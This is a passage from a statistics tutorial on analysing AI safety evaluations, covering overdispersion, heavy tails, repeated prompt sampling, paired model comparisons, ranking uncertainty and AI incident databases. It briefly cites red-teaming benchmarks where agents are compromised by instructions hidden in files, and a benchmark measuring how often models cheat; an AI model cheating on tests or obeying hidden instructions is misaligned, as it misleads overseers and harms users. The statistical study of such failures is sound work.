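However, Fletcher's correction makes no difference in the most common kind of safety evaluation. If every scenario has the same number of runs and the AI model is the only explanatory variable, each model has a single fitted mean and its residuals sum to zero, so s̄ is zero. The correction matters for deployments with unequal exposure and for regressions with additional explanatory variables.

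Analysts should also check which estimate of the dispersion φ their software reports. In *mgcv::gam() scale parameter estimates for quasibinomial error models*, Maindonald (2021) fitted a regression of cholera deaths on water supply, elevation and the poor rate. The Pearson estimate of φ was 33.5 and Fletcher's estimate, calculated by hand, was 30.1, but mgcv reported 2.9 by default. Standard errors based on the Pearson estimate would have been 3.4 times as large as those based on the default.

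Even with a good estimate of φ, intervals based on a normal approximation can fail when counts are sparse. Budig and colleagues used a version of Fletcher's correction to predict the results of future control groups in animal studies. In their simulations, normal-approximation intervals often missed the future counts more than intended, particularly with few earlier studies or small expected counts. Setting the limits by simulation, separately for each category, generally brought coverage closer to the intended level.

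### One scenario with most of the failures

An evaluation can also have many failures that come almost entirely from one scenario. For example, 12 scenarios with equal exposure might have failure counts of 30, 1, 1, 1 and eight zeros. The total is 33, the mean is 2.75 and the squared deviations add up to about 812.

| Method | Standard error of the log failure rate | 95% interval for failures per scenario |
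|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.17 | 2.0 to 3.9 |
| Quasi-Poisson, φ̂ = 26.9 | 0.90 | 0.5 to 16 |
| Sandwich, uncorrected | 0.86 | 0.5 to 15 |

The Poisson interval is clearly far too narrow. The other two look suitably cautious, but they are already close to the widest intervals that these methods can produce. The sandwich variance of the log failure rate is

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (Σyᵢ)² = Σyᵢ² / (Σyᵢ)² − 1/n.

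Expanding (Σyᵢ)² gives Σyᵢ² plus the products of different counts. These products cannot be negative because counts cannot be, so Σyᵢ² is at most (Σyᵢ)² and the sandwich variance is at most 1 − 1/n. The quasi-Poisson variance is n/(n − 1) times as large, so it is at most 1. It equals 1 exactly when a single scenario has all the failures, however many there are.

With a standard error of at most 1, the upper end of the usual 95% interval cannot exceed e^1.96 = 7.1 times the estimate. Using the t value for 12 scenarios raises this factor only to 9.0. If the true average exceeds the estimate by a larger factor, the interval will miss it.

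This happens easily when the sample contains no severe scenario. Without the scenario that had 30 failures, the evaluator would have seen three failures in 11 scenarios, an average of 0.27, with a quasi-Poisson standard error of 0.52 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.75. The error bar would have been narrower than before, although the estimate would have been a tenth of what it was.

Suppose one in a hundred possible scenarios averages 300 failures and the rest average 0.3. The true average is 3.3, but 89% of samples of 12 scenarios contain no severe scenario. Those samples typically give estimates around 0.3, and even the largest possible standard error would put the upper end of the confidence interval at only about 2.1. An evaluator would need 299 scenarios to have a 95% chance of including at least one severe one.

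The zero-failure calculation better shows what a sample could have missed. If none of 12 scenarios is severe, severe scenarios could still make up as much as 22% of the pool. For yes/no runs, this limit also caps the average failure rate, because a scenario cannot fail in more than 100% of its runs. For counts with no maximum, the average has no such cap unless the analyst assumes something about how quickly extreme counts become rare.

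### Heavy tails

In many kinds of data, extreme values become rare only slowly. Under a *power law* with exponent β, the probability of exceeding a large value x falls in proportion to x^(−β). If β is below 2, the variance is infinite. The average squared deviation then keeps growing with the sample size, because larger samples tend to contain larger values, so the sandwich estimator has no fixed variance to estimate.

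Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, show that cluster sizes can cause this problem even if the individual observations are well behaved. They prove that if observations in the same cluster are positively correlated, the cluster totals have infinite variance whenever the cluster sizes do. In an American survey of 4,808 men, 629 came from California, and the sizes of the larger state samples followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.76. For an AI company, the clusters could be customers, a few of whom run far more agent sessions than the rest.

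Sasaki and Wang simulated 50 clusters and tested true hypotheses 10,000 times in each setting, with an intended false positive rate of 5%. The jackknife in the table below estimates the variance by leaving out one cluster at a time.

| Power-law exponent of cluster sizes | Usual clustered sandwich | Jackknife | Weighted sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
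| 1 | 27.2% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

Their weighted method divides each cluster's contribution by its size, so that no cluster dominates. It works about equally well at every exponent, but it estimates a different quantity. For agent sessions, it gives the failure rate for an average customer instead of an average session. If an agent fails most often at the largest customer, the weighted rate is lower than the share of sessions that fail. A later paper, *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, offers methods that adapt to both normal and heavy-tailed cases.

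The outcomes can also have heavy tails. In *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows*, Egger, Ji and Wang (2026) studied trade, migration and foreign investment between pairs of countries. Economists usually analyse such flows with a Poisson regression and sandwich standard errors, as an evaluator might do with failure counts. Nearly all the estimated tail exponents were between 0.5 and 1.9.

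Egger and colleagues proved that for exponents between 1 and 2 the regression estimates still approach the true values, but more slowly than usual. With an exponent of 1.5, halving the typical error takes eight times as much data instead of four. The estimates also no longer follow a bell curve, so they recompute the estimate on many smaller random samples of the data. These samples often lack the most extreme observations, so they show how much the estimate depends on those observations. The resulting intervals were 2.3 to 2.7 times as wide as the sandwich intervals, and some standard results were no longer significant.

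If every scenario has the same number of yes/no runs, the variance cannot be infinite, because a scenario's failure count cannot exceed its number of runs. The variance could be infinite for counts of harmful actions or for customers of very different sizes. Sasaki and Wang plotted the log of each cluster's rank against the log of its size, which gives a straight line for a power law. An evaluator could do the same with a large set of deployments, but 12 or 25 scenarios are too few to show the shape of the tail.

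### Prompts repeated a hundred times

Failures can also be rare within a scenario, in which case a few runs will usually miss them. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four older AI models, including GPT-4o, on prompts from the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark. With three runs per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. Further runs produced failures in many of these pairs, even at a temperature of zero. For some prompts, the models alternated between refusing and complying. Most estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs.

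A companion paper by the same author, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, reports details for 90 prompts with up to 100 runs each. For all four AI models, the share of prompts without a failure was lower with 100 runs than with three, because more runs give each prompt more chances to produce a failure.

| Failure probability per run | Chance of no failure in 3 runs | Chance of no failure in 100 runs |
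|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 97% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% |

Broadwater also concludes that tests with few runs underestimate the risk. Such tests do tend to underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but not the average failure rate. If the conditions stay the same, each run has the same chance of failing, so the average over three runs has the same expected value as the average over a hundred.

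In the companion paper, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal safety scores with three runs per prompt (0.978 and 0.989), but failed in 19.5% and 7.8% of runs in the longer test. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since the safety score gives half credit to answers that neither refuse clearly nor cause harm, while the failure rate counts them as full failures. With half credit in both tests, Gemma would score about 0.88 in the longer test. This is still 0.10 below its score with three runs per prompt, a gap of about six standard errors if the runs of each prompt are independent, so something other than the number of runs probably differed between the tests.

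The comparison between models also depends on the definition of failure. Gemma's failure rate is 4.2 times that of GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful answers count as failures, 11.4 times if unclear refusals also count, and 2.5 times if incoherent answers count too.

### More runs or more scenarios

The best use of a fixed number of runs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The limits below are for 1,000 runs without a failure. The limit on the average rate is valid for any ρ, and the limit for one tested scenario assumes that its runs are independent given its failure probability.

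| Scenarios × runs | Upper limit on the average failure rate of all such scenarios | Upper limit on the failure rate of one tested scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 40 × 25 | 7.2% | 11% |
| 200 × 5 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.3% | 95% |

A developer who has just fixed a known failure needs to run the scenario in which it occurred many times, because a scenario that still fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single run. A regulator worried about unknown failures needs many different scenarios, since repeating the same ones can't reveal a failure that occurs only in untested situations.

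In the example with 30 failures in one of 12 scenarios, a hundred further runs of that scenario would show precisely how badly the AI model fails in it, but not how common such scenarios are. One severe scenario in a sample of 12 is compatible with severe scenarios making up anywhere from 0.2% to 38% of all scenarios, and only new scenarios can narrow that range.

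## Comparing two models on the same scenarios

Evaluators usually want to know which of two AI models fails less often. The simplest comparison treats their results as two unrelated samples. On V³AST-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 19.1% of its runs and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in 16.6%. The table gives the standard error of this 2.6-point gap under two assumptions, along with z, the gap divided by its standard error.

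| Units treated as independent | Standard error, Opus 4.8 | Standard error, Qwen3.8-Max | Standard error of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Combinations of task and harness | 1.30 | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.6 |

If runs were independent, the p-value would be 0.005. Allowing for correlation within combinations raises it to 0.12, so the apparent significance disappears.

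Even the second row is only approximate. The same tasks recur in several harnesses, which probably makes 1.66 too small. The two AI models also faced many of the same tasks, and ignoring this probably makes 1.66 too large. Finally, the two failure rates cover different sets of tasks, because each AI model has its own eligible tasks and only Qwen3.8-Max ran in Codex. In the four harnesses that both used, Feng and colleagues report these shares of tasks with at least one compromised run out of four:

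| Harness | Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent | 28.7% | 19.8% |
| Claude Code | 20.9% | 33.3% |
| OpenCode | 23.7% | 28.8% |
| Pi | 27.7% | 18.7% |

The averages are almost identical, at 25.3% and 25.2%, but Opus 4.8 is 12 points better in Claude Code and 9 points worse in Pi. Each of these gaps has a standard error of about 4 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. The overall ranking is therefore of little use for judging how the models compare in any one harness.

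### How pairing removes shared difficulty

Suppose AI models A and B both attempt n scenarios, with m runs each. Let aₛ and bₛ be the shares of runs that they fail in scenario s, and let dₛ = bₛ − aₛ. The average of these differences is the gap between the two failure rates. The variance of a single difference is

Var(d) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance. If the same scenarios tend to be hard for both AI models, the covariance is positive and the unpaired standard error is too large.

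To see where the covariance comes from, let αₛ and βₛ be the true failure probabilities of A and B in scenario s. Each observed share is the true probability plus noise from a limited number of runs. The noise in A's runs is independent of the noise in B's, so only the true probabilities can covary. The variance of the average difference is therefore

Var(d̄) = (1/n) × [Var(β − α) + E(α(1 − α))/m + E(β(1 − β))/m],

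where E is the average over scenarios. The first term depends on how much the gap between the AI models varies from scenario to scenario. The variation in difficulty itself has dropped out. If B's failure probability is five points higher than A's in every scenario, the first term is zero, even if failure probabilities range from 0% to 95%.

Miller estimates the paired standard error directly from the differences:

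SE = √{[1/(n − 1)] × Σₛ (dₛ − d̄)² / n}.

If scenarios come in related groups, such as one task in several harnesses, the clustered formula works on the differences too:

SE = (1/n) × √{Σ_c [Σ_(s in c) (dₛ − d̄)]²}.

An invented evaluation with eight scenarios and ten runs of each shows how much pairing can matter.

| AI model | Failures in each scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 6, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 22 |
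| B | 10, 9, 7, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 33 |
| B minus A | 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 11 |

The failure rates are 27.5% and 41.3%, a gap of 13.8 points. Both sets of counts are heavily overdispersed, with φ between 6 and 7. Pairing the results by scenario gives the gap a standard error of 5.0 points and a 95% interval of 2 to 26 points, using the t value for eight scenarios. An unpaired comparison that allows for overdispersion has a standard error of 18.8 points, which makes the gap look like noise. The binomial formula ignores overdispersion, and its standard error of 7.4 points is still larger than the paired one. A paired comparison can therefore be precise even when φ is large for each AI model.

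Pairing does not always shrink the standard error. If A fails mainly when a user makes a harmful request and B fails mainly when a file contains a hidden instruction, the covariance between their failures is negative, and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one but still correct.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. Extra runs do little to make the estimate of a single AI model's failure rate more precise. In a paired comparison, though, much of the variation in difficulty cancels, so more of the remaining variation comes from the randomness of individual runs, which extra runs average out. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

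Wang found the same pattern in tests of coding and mathematics. In one case, two AI models trained from the same starting point attempted 500 programming problems. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each model's results over five successive training checkpoints. All of Wang's data measure correctness, and the pattern may differ for safety failures if safety training changes which scenarios an AI model fails, because extra runs don't reduce that kind of variation.

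### Regression with one effect per scenario

A regression can make the same comparison and also adjust for other variables. For failure counts, the analyst gives every scenario its own intercept γₛ:

mean count = exposure × exp(γₛ + βx),

where x is 0 for A and 1 for B, and exp(β) is the rate ratio. The intercepts absorb the differences in difficulty. With equal exposure, the estimated ratio is simply B's total divided by A's, or 33/22 = 1.5 in the example, as in an unpaired analysis. Only the standard error changes. Clustering by scenario gives

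Var(log rate ratio) ≈ Σₛ (bₛ/Y_B − aₛ/Y_A)²,

where aₛ and bₛ are now failure counts and Y_A and Y_B are their totals. If both AI models' failures are spread over the scenarios in the same proportions, every term is zero. In the example the standard error is 0.15, compared with 0.53 without pairing.

Scenarios in which neither AI model fails contribute nothing to this formula. *Conditional Poisson models* (Armstrong, Gasparrini and Tobias, 2014) describes a version of this regression for deaths and air pollution. It treats the total count in each group as fixed, so the intercepts don't have to be estimated. The paper notes that groups with no deaths can be dropped because they don't affect the result. Software sometimes has to drop them, because the estimates may not exist until some observations are removed, according to *ppmlhdfe* (2019), which describes a program for Poisson regressions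 with very many intercepts.

Only six of the eight scenarios in the example carry information about the ratio, because neither model failed in the other two. An analyst who overlooks this may apply small-sample corrections for eight scenarios and get a 95% interval for the ratio of 1.02 to 2.2, whereas corrections for six give 0.97 to 2.3. The two scenarios without failures still matter for the difference in failure rates, and leaving them out would raise the gap from 13.8 to 18.3 percentage points.

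Logistic regression, which analyses yes/no outcomes, discards more scenarios. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) explains that when a group's outcomes are all the same, its intercept is infinite, so software removes the group. The removed groups include scenarios in which both AI models fail every run.

A's runs and B's runs of the same scenario should also be in one cluster, but it is easy to treat them as two. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, 2019) describes the equivalent mistake in experiments that match units, such as villages, into pairs and treat one unit of each pair. Researchers often include an intercept for each pair but cluster by village. Once each scenario has its own intercept, A's runs and B's runs contribute equal amounts to the estimating equation. Adding two equal amounts before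 squaring gives twice as much as squaring them separately, so using two clusters halves the estimated variance. A test with an intended false positive rate of 5% then has an actual rate of 16.5%.

This mistake has affected published results. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar reanalysed 372 regressions from paired experiments. The effect was significant in 162 of them originally, and in 109 with standard errors clustered by pair.

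Quasi-Poisson standard errors are a weaker alternative because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, estimates of φ are unreliable when each group has few events.

### Two generations of Opus

Feng and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 on the 719 task-harness combinations eligible for both. They again counted a combination as compromised if at least one of its four runs was compromised.

| | Opus 4.8 compromised | Opus 4.8 not compromised |
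|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 compromised | 176 | 227 |
| Opus 4.6 not compromised | 7 | 309 |

The share of compromised combinations fell from 56.1% to 25.5%, a gap of 30.6 points. A *sign test* uses only the 234 combinations on which the two AI models differ. If they were equally safe, each would be the worse one in about half of these. The observed split is 227 to 7, and

z = (227 − 7)/√234 = 14.4.

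This treats the combinations as independent, although each task can appear in four harnesses. In the worst case, a task has the same outcome in all four, which makes the variance four times as large and halves z to 7.2. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how similar the harnesses are.

Pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 2.5 points to 1.8. The variance falls by nearly half because the two AI models' outcomes have a correlation of 0.47. This agrees with Wang's finding that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one AI model's scores.

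A correlation this strong could also change the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max. If their results had a correlation of 0.47 across combinations, the standard error of the gap would fall from 1.66 to about 1.2 points, and z would rise from 1.6 to about 2.1. Clustering by task would lower z again. Settling the question would require the matched results for each task.

The sign test shows that the newer AI model did better, but not why. Feng and colleagues say that the matched comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The settings also differed in Mini-SWE-agent, where Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning and Opus 4.8 ran with it. When Feng and colleagues compared these modes for Opus 4.8 in that harness, the failure rate per run was 27% without reasoning and 23% with it, although the temperature also changed. That difference is small compared with the gap between the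 generations.

The improvement was also uneven, which the average does not show. The share of compromised combinations fell by 40.4 percentage points for attacks hidden in files and other material, but by 20.6 points for harmful requests from the user.

### Differences and ratios

The same table can give very different summary numbers. Opus 4.6 had 403 compromised combinations and Opus 4.8 had 183, so the ratio of their rates is 2.2. A logistic regression instead estimates an *odds ratio*, where the odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. The version designed for matched pairs uses only the combinations on which the AI models differ, and gives 227/7 = 32. An ordinary logistic regression with an intercept for each combination gives the square of this, about 1,050, because estimating each intercept from only two outcomes doubles the log odds ratio. Reading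 either odds ratio as a ratio of failure rates would greatly overstate how much safer Opus 4.8 is.

Differences and ratios can also rank pairs of models in opposite orders. On Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's rate is 3.3 percentage points above GPT-6.2 Astra's and five times as high. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is 11.9 points above Grok 4.7's but only 1.2 times as high. Switching from Fable 5.2 to Astra would prevent about 33 cheating runs in a thousand, and switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Grok 4.7 would prevent about 119.

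The difference between the two models' average failure counts is more useful than the ratio for estimating how many failures choosing the safer model would prevent in conditions like those of the test. If the evaluator adds easy scenarios that neither model fails, the difference shrinks but the ratio stays the same. The ratio may therefore carry over better to ordinary use, where failures are presumably rarer than in a test designed to provoke them. But this assumes that the ratio is similar in easy and hard scenarios, which the evaluator should check.

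When failures are few, the choice of scale can determine whether a result is significant. Suppose model A fails in 1 of 1,000 independent runs and model B fails in 7 of another 1,000.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval | Excludes equal rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.6 points | 0.05 to 1.15 points | Yes |
| Ratio | 7 | 0.9 to 57 | No |

Both intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when one model has only a single failure. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If the AI models were equally safe, each of the eight failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur 7% of the time. The evidence is suggestive but not significant at the 5% level, and an evaluator who reported only the difference would overstate the evidence.

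### Choosing the best of many AI models

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark covers 20 AI models, which makes 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally safe, about nine or ten pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. *Holm's correction* limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. To be significant, the largest gap must be about 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

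The winner's score is also biased. If 20 equally safe AI models have independent errors of the same size, the best score is on average 1.9 standard errors better than the true rate. With a standard error of 2 points, the winner looks almost 4 points safer than it is. Retesting the winner on new scenarios removes this bias.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses paired tests to calculate a confidence interval for each AI model's rank. If two of ten AI models are significantly better than a given one and five are significantly worse, the interval for its rank is 3 to 5. The results below, for the five safest AI models, come from applying this idea to V³AST-Bench with unpaired tests, Holm's correction for all 55 pairs, and combinations treated as independent.

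| AI model | Failure rate | Observed rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.6% | 1 | 1–2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19.1% | 2 | 1–2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.6% | 3 | 3–4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.7% | 4 | 3–5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.5% | 5 | 4–5 |

The data clearly separate the top two AI models from the rest but do not show which of the two is safer. Clustering the standard errors by task would probably widen some of the confidence intervals.

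A ranking can look much more certain than this if the evaluator only reruns the benchmark. Feng and colleagues measured how stable their ranking was by comparing the order of the AI models across four repetitions of the same tasks. Another repetition would put Qwen3.8-Max ahead of Opus 4.8 more than 99% of the time. But based on the unpaired standard error of 1.66 points, a new set of tasks of the same size would reverse their order about one time in seven.

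Neuhof and Benjamini demonstrate this with 15 AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as independent, each AI model had a distinct rank. The ranks were almost as clear when they treated the prompt wordings as the sampled units, but when they treated the subjects that way, many intervals overlapped and three AI models could each have been fourth.

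*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a similar result for 22 language models. Some pairs differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

Wang points out that the paired standard error between two similar AI models may be very small, while a third model fails different questions from both. One error bar per model cannot describe all three comparisons, so a leaderboard needs either a table of pairwise differences or published results for each scenario.

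### Reporting a comparison

A confidence interval for the difference between two models is a better basis for comparison than separate error bars on a chart. Arawjo (2026) notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that many AI companies plot bars of one standard error on each side, often without a label. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test of significance, because intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Overlapping intervals therefore do not rule out a significant difference. Pairing the results by scenario usually makes the p-value smaller still.

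The two generations of Opus show what a complete report could contain.

1. **Define the claim before looking at the results.** The claim here is that Opus 4.8 causes harm on fewer tasks of this kind than Opus 4.6 in the same four harnesses. The sampled unit is the task.
2. **Match the scenarios and report the exclusions.** There were 768 eligible combinations for Opus 4.6 and 769 for Opus 4.8, of which 719 were eligible for both.
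3. **Publish the paired counts.** Both AI models were compromised on 176 combinations, only Opus 4.6 on 227, only Opus 4.8 on 7, and neither on 309.
4. **Calculate the difference with a clustered standard error.** The gap is 30.6 points. Without the results for each task, the worst case for clustering gives a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% interval from 24 to 38 points.
5. **Add the ratio.** The rate for Opus 4.6 is 2.2 times that for Opus 4.8, with a worst-case 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.7.
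6. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** Feng and colleagues made three such comparisons between generations. Even if the analyst corrected for all 55 pairs of AI models in the benchmark, the threshold would be 3.3 standard errors, and the sign test gives at least 7.2.
7. **Say whether the difference is large enough to matter.** Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and testing whether the gap exceeds it. The whole interval here lies far above 2 points.

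## Incident tallies from deployed systems

Feng and colleagues could compare two generations of Opus closely because they chose the tasks, ran both AI models on them and checked every run. Nobody does this for failures in public use. Users decide what an AI system attempts, companies rarely publish how much people use it, and a failure enters the record only if someone notices and reports it. The mean number of entries in such a record is a product of four factors:

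exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share reported × entries per reported failure.

An evaluator knows the exposure and counts each failure once, so the failure rate is the only unknown apart from scoring errors. In a tally of incidents from deployed systems, the exposure, the failure rate, how accurately failures are identified, and how many times each one is counted can all change.

The best-known tallies come from news stories. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database (AIID) contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases like this hold only what someone has published or volunteered. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that such databases favour dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms.

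Even when the law requires companies to report incidents, counts can change because the reporting rules change. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving. At first they had to report any physical contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold to something closer to what human drivers report to the police. A fall in the count after that date could therefore reflect the higher threshold rather than safer cars.

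One event can also produce several entries. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 1,692 federal crash records described only 977 incidents, partly because companies filed updates and two companies often had to report the same crash. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) lists duplicates, unverified information and missing exposure among the obstacles to using these records for comparisons. With about 1.7 records per incident, an analyst who counted records would find a φ of at least 1.7, even if the incidents themselves followed a Poisson distribution.

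A single entry can also cover thousands of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one person, and 12 for 2025. Those 12 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, because a few of them summarised many cases. The estimated number of harms therefore rose at least five-thousandfold, while the number of entries rose sixfold.

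### Why more reports do not correct the bias

Suppose AI systems A and B have equal exposure and cause equal harm per use, but the record includes 60% of A's incidents and only 30% of B's. The true rate ratio of B to A is 1, but the estimate tends to 0.5. The table shows the interval around that estimate when the report counts equal their expected values.

| True incidents per system | Reports, A and B | 95% interval for the ratio, Poisson | 95% interval, φ = 4 |
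|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 and 6 | 0.19–1.33 | 0.07–3.5 |
| 100 | 60 and 30 | 0.32–0.78 | 0.21–1.20 |
| 1,000 | 600 and 300 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.38–0.66 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 and 3,000 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.46–0.55 |

With few reports, the intervals are wide enough to include the true ratio. As reports accumulate, they narrow around the wrong value. A correction for overdispersion delays this but cannot prevent it. Sandwich standard errors do no better, as Freedman's warning about bias implies. They are computed from residuals around the average number of reported incidents, so they don't account for incidents that went unreported.

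Incomplete reporting can even hide overdispersion. Let the true number of incidents have mean μ and variance φμ, and suppose each incident independently has probability q of being reported. The reported count then has mean qμ and variance q(1 − q)μ + q²φμ. Dividing the variance by the mean gives

φ of the reported count = 1 + q(φ − 1).

If the true φ is 5 and only one incident in ten is reported, the reported counts have a φ of 1.4. Underreporting can therefore make overdispersed counts look almost Poisson.

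A confidence interval has to include uncertainty about reporting. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a simple method in which the analyst states that an estimate is right to within some factor u and treats its logarithm as normally distributed. In the example with 600 and 300 reports, suppose the analyst assumes that both systems have the same reporting share but knows each share only to within a factor of 2. The standard error of the log rate ratio rises from 0.07 to 0.51, and the Poisson interval widens from 0.44–0.57 to 0.19–1.35. With unlimited reports, it would still run from 0.19 to 1.33. Only better information about reporting, such as an audit of a random sample of sessions, could narrow it further.

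Comparing one system with itself over time is safer, because the share of incidents that get reported cancels out of the ratio if it is constant. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate trends in harm and exposure separately and compare them. If experts cannot place a quantity within two orders of magnitude, they give no estimate and label the trend unclassifiable. The comparison still fails if the reported share changes, for example because a lawsuit makes journalists look for similar cases.

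### Correlation from month to month

Incident counts in successive months tend to resemble each other. A faulty release may stay in use for several months, and a prominent story can prompt further reports. Suppose counts one month apart have correlation r, counts two months apart r², and so on. Adding up the covariances, as for repeated runs of a scenario, multiplies the variance of a long-run average by

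1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

At r = 0.5 this factor is 3, so a standard error that assumes independence is too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Five years of monthly counts then carry about as much information as 20 independent months.

A quasi-Poisson correction does not account for correlation between months. For a constant mean, φ̂ depends only on how far the counts lie from their average, so shuffling the months would not change it. If φ is 2 and the correlation r between adjacent months is 0.5, the variance of the average is six times the Poisson value, and φ accounts for only a factor of two.

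Newey and West (1987), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, extended the sandwich to time series. Their version adds the products of terms from months up to L apart, which the ordinary sandwich leaves out:

M = Σₜ uₜ² + 2 × Σₖ wₖ × Σₜ uₜuₜ₋ₖ, with wₖ = 1 − k/(L + 1) for k = 1 to L.

Here uₜ is month t's term in the estimating equation. The weights wₖ shrink as months get further apart, which prevents a negative variance estimate. Giving full weight to every product of two months' terms would make M zero, as clustering by judge does when one judge scores all runs.

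The analyst has to choose L. If r is 0.5 and L is 3, the standard error is still 17% too small even in a very long series, because the formula leaves out some of the correlation and gives less weight to the rest. Raising L to 12 reduces the shortfall to 5%, but it adds many noisy products and so requires a longer series.

Ten annual totals are far too few for a reliable sandwich standard error. Adding months into years removes most short-lived correlation. If the correlation between successive months is 0.5, it is only about 0.06 between successive annual totals. But changes in technology, law or press attention can last for years, and the correlation they cause is hard to detect because an estimate from ten values is uncertain by about ±0.6. If successive years have a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary sandwich standard error is about 47% too small. The Newey–West version with L = 1 is still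 about 40% too small, because slow changes shift the ten-year average and so barely appear as deviations from it.

### Outbreak detection with the quasi-Poisson

Public health agencies also work with incomplete reports, and one of their standard methods uses quasi-Poisson regression. Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, designed an alarm that checks each week's cases against earlier years. In its usual form it works as follows:

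1. Take the counts from the same week of the year, and from the three weeks on either side, in each of the past five years. This gives 35 baseline weeks.
2. Fit a quasi-Poisson regression to them, with a time trend if the data support one, and estimate φ.
3. Reduce the weight of baseline weeks with unusually high counts, which may be past outbreaks, and fit the regression again.
4. Predict the current week's count and calculate an upper limit from φ and the uncertainty of the prediction.
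5. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds the limit, unless there were fewer than five cases in the past four weeks.

If the method predicts ten cases for a week, and the analyst sets the limit so that an ordinary week exceeds it about 0.5% of the time, the limit is about 19 cases under the Poisson model (φ = 1) and 24 with φ = 2. These limits ignore uncertainty in the prediction. A week with 21 cases would set off an alarm only under the Poisson model.

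The method can work with incomplete reporting, because a constant reporting share lowers the baseline and the current week's count by the same proportion. But reporting and exposure must change slowly, reports must arrive promptly, and counts must be large enough for an increase to stand out.

AI incident records meet none of these conditions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID between July 2014 and February 2025. Entries appeared an average of 170 days after the event, and 57% of months had no incident. Deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over that period. From 2019 no month had more than four incidents, so the five-case rule would have suppressed almost every alarm. Without that rule, the limit for an average of 0.62 incidents a month would be about four. If the incident rate tripled, a given month would have only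 about a 12% chance of reaching that limit. AI agents have changed so much within a single year that they have no five comparable baseline years.

### Incident records compared with mandatory reports

The same study tested whether other surveillance methods could extract a useful signal from the AIID. The researchers could check this against records from California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They used rules based on the level and trend of the counts to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They did this separately for the AIID and the mandatory reports.

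The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, is

(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A search for abrupt shifts found three in the AIID and five in the mandatory reports, of which only two coincided. The exact figures may be inaccurate, since the paper counts 85 months in a period that spans 74.

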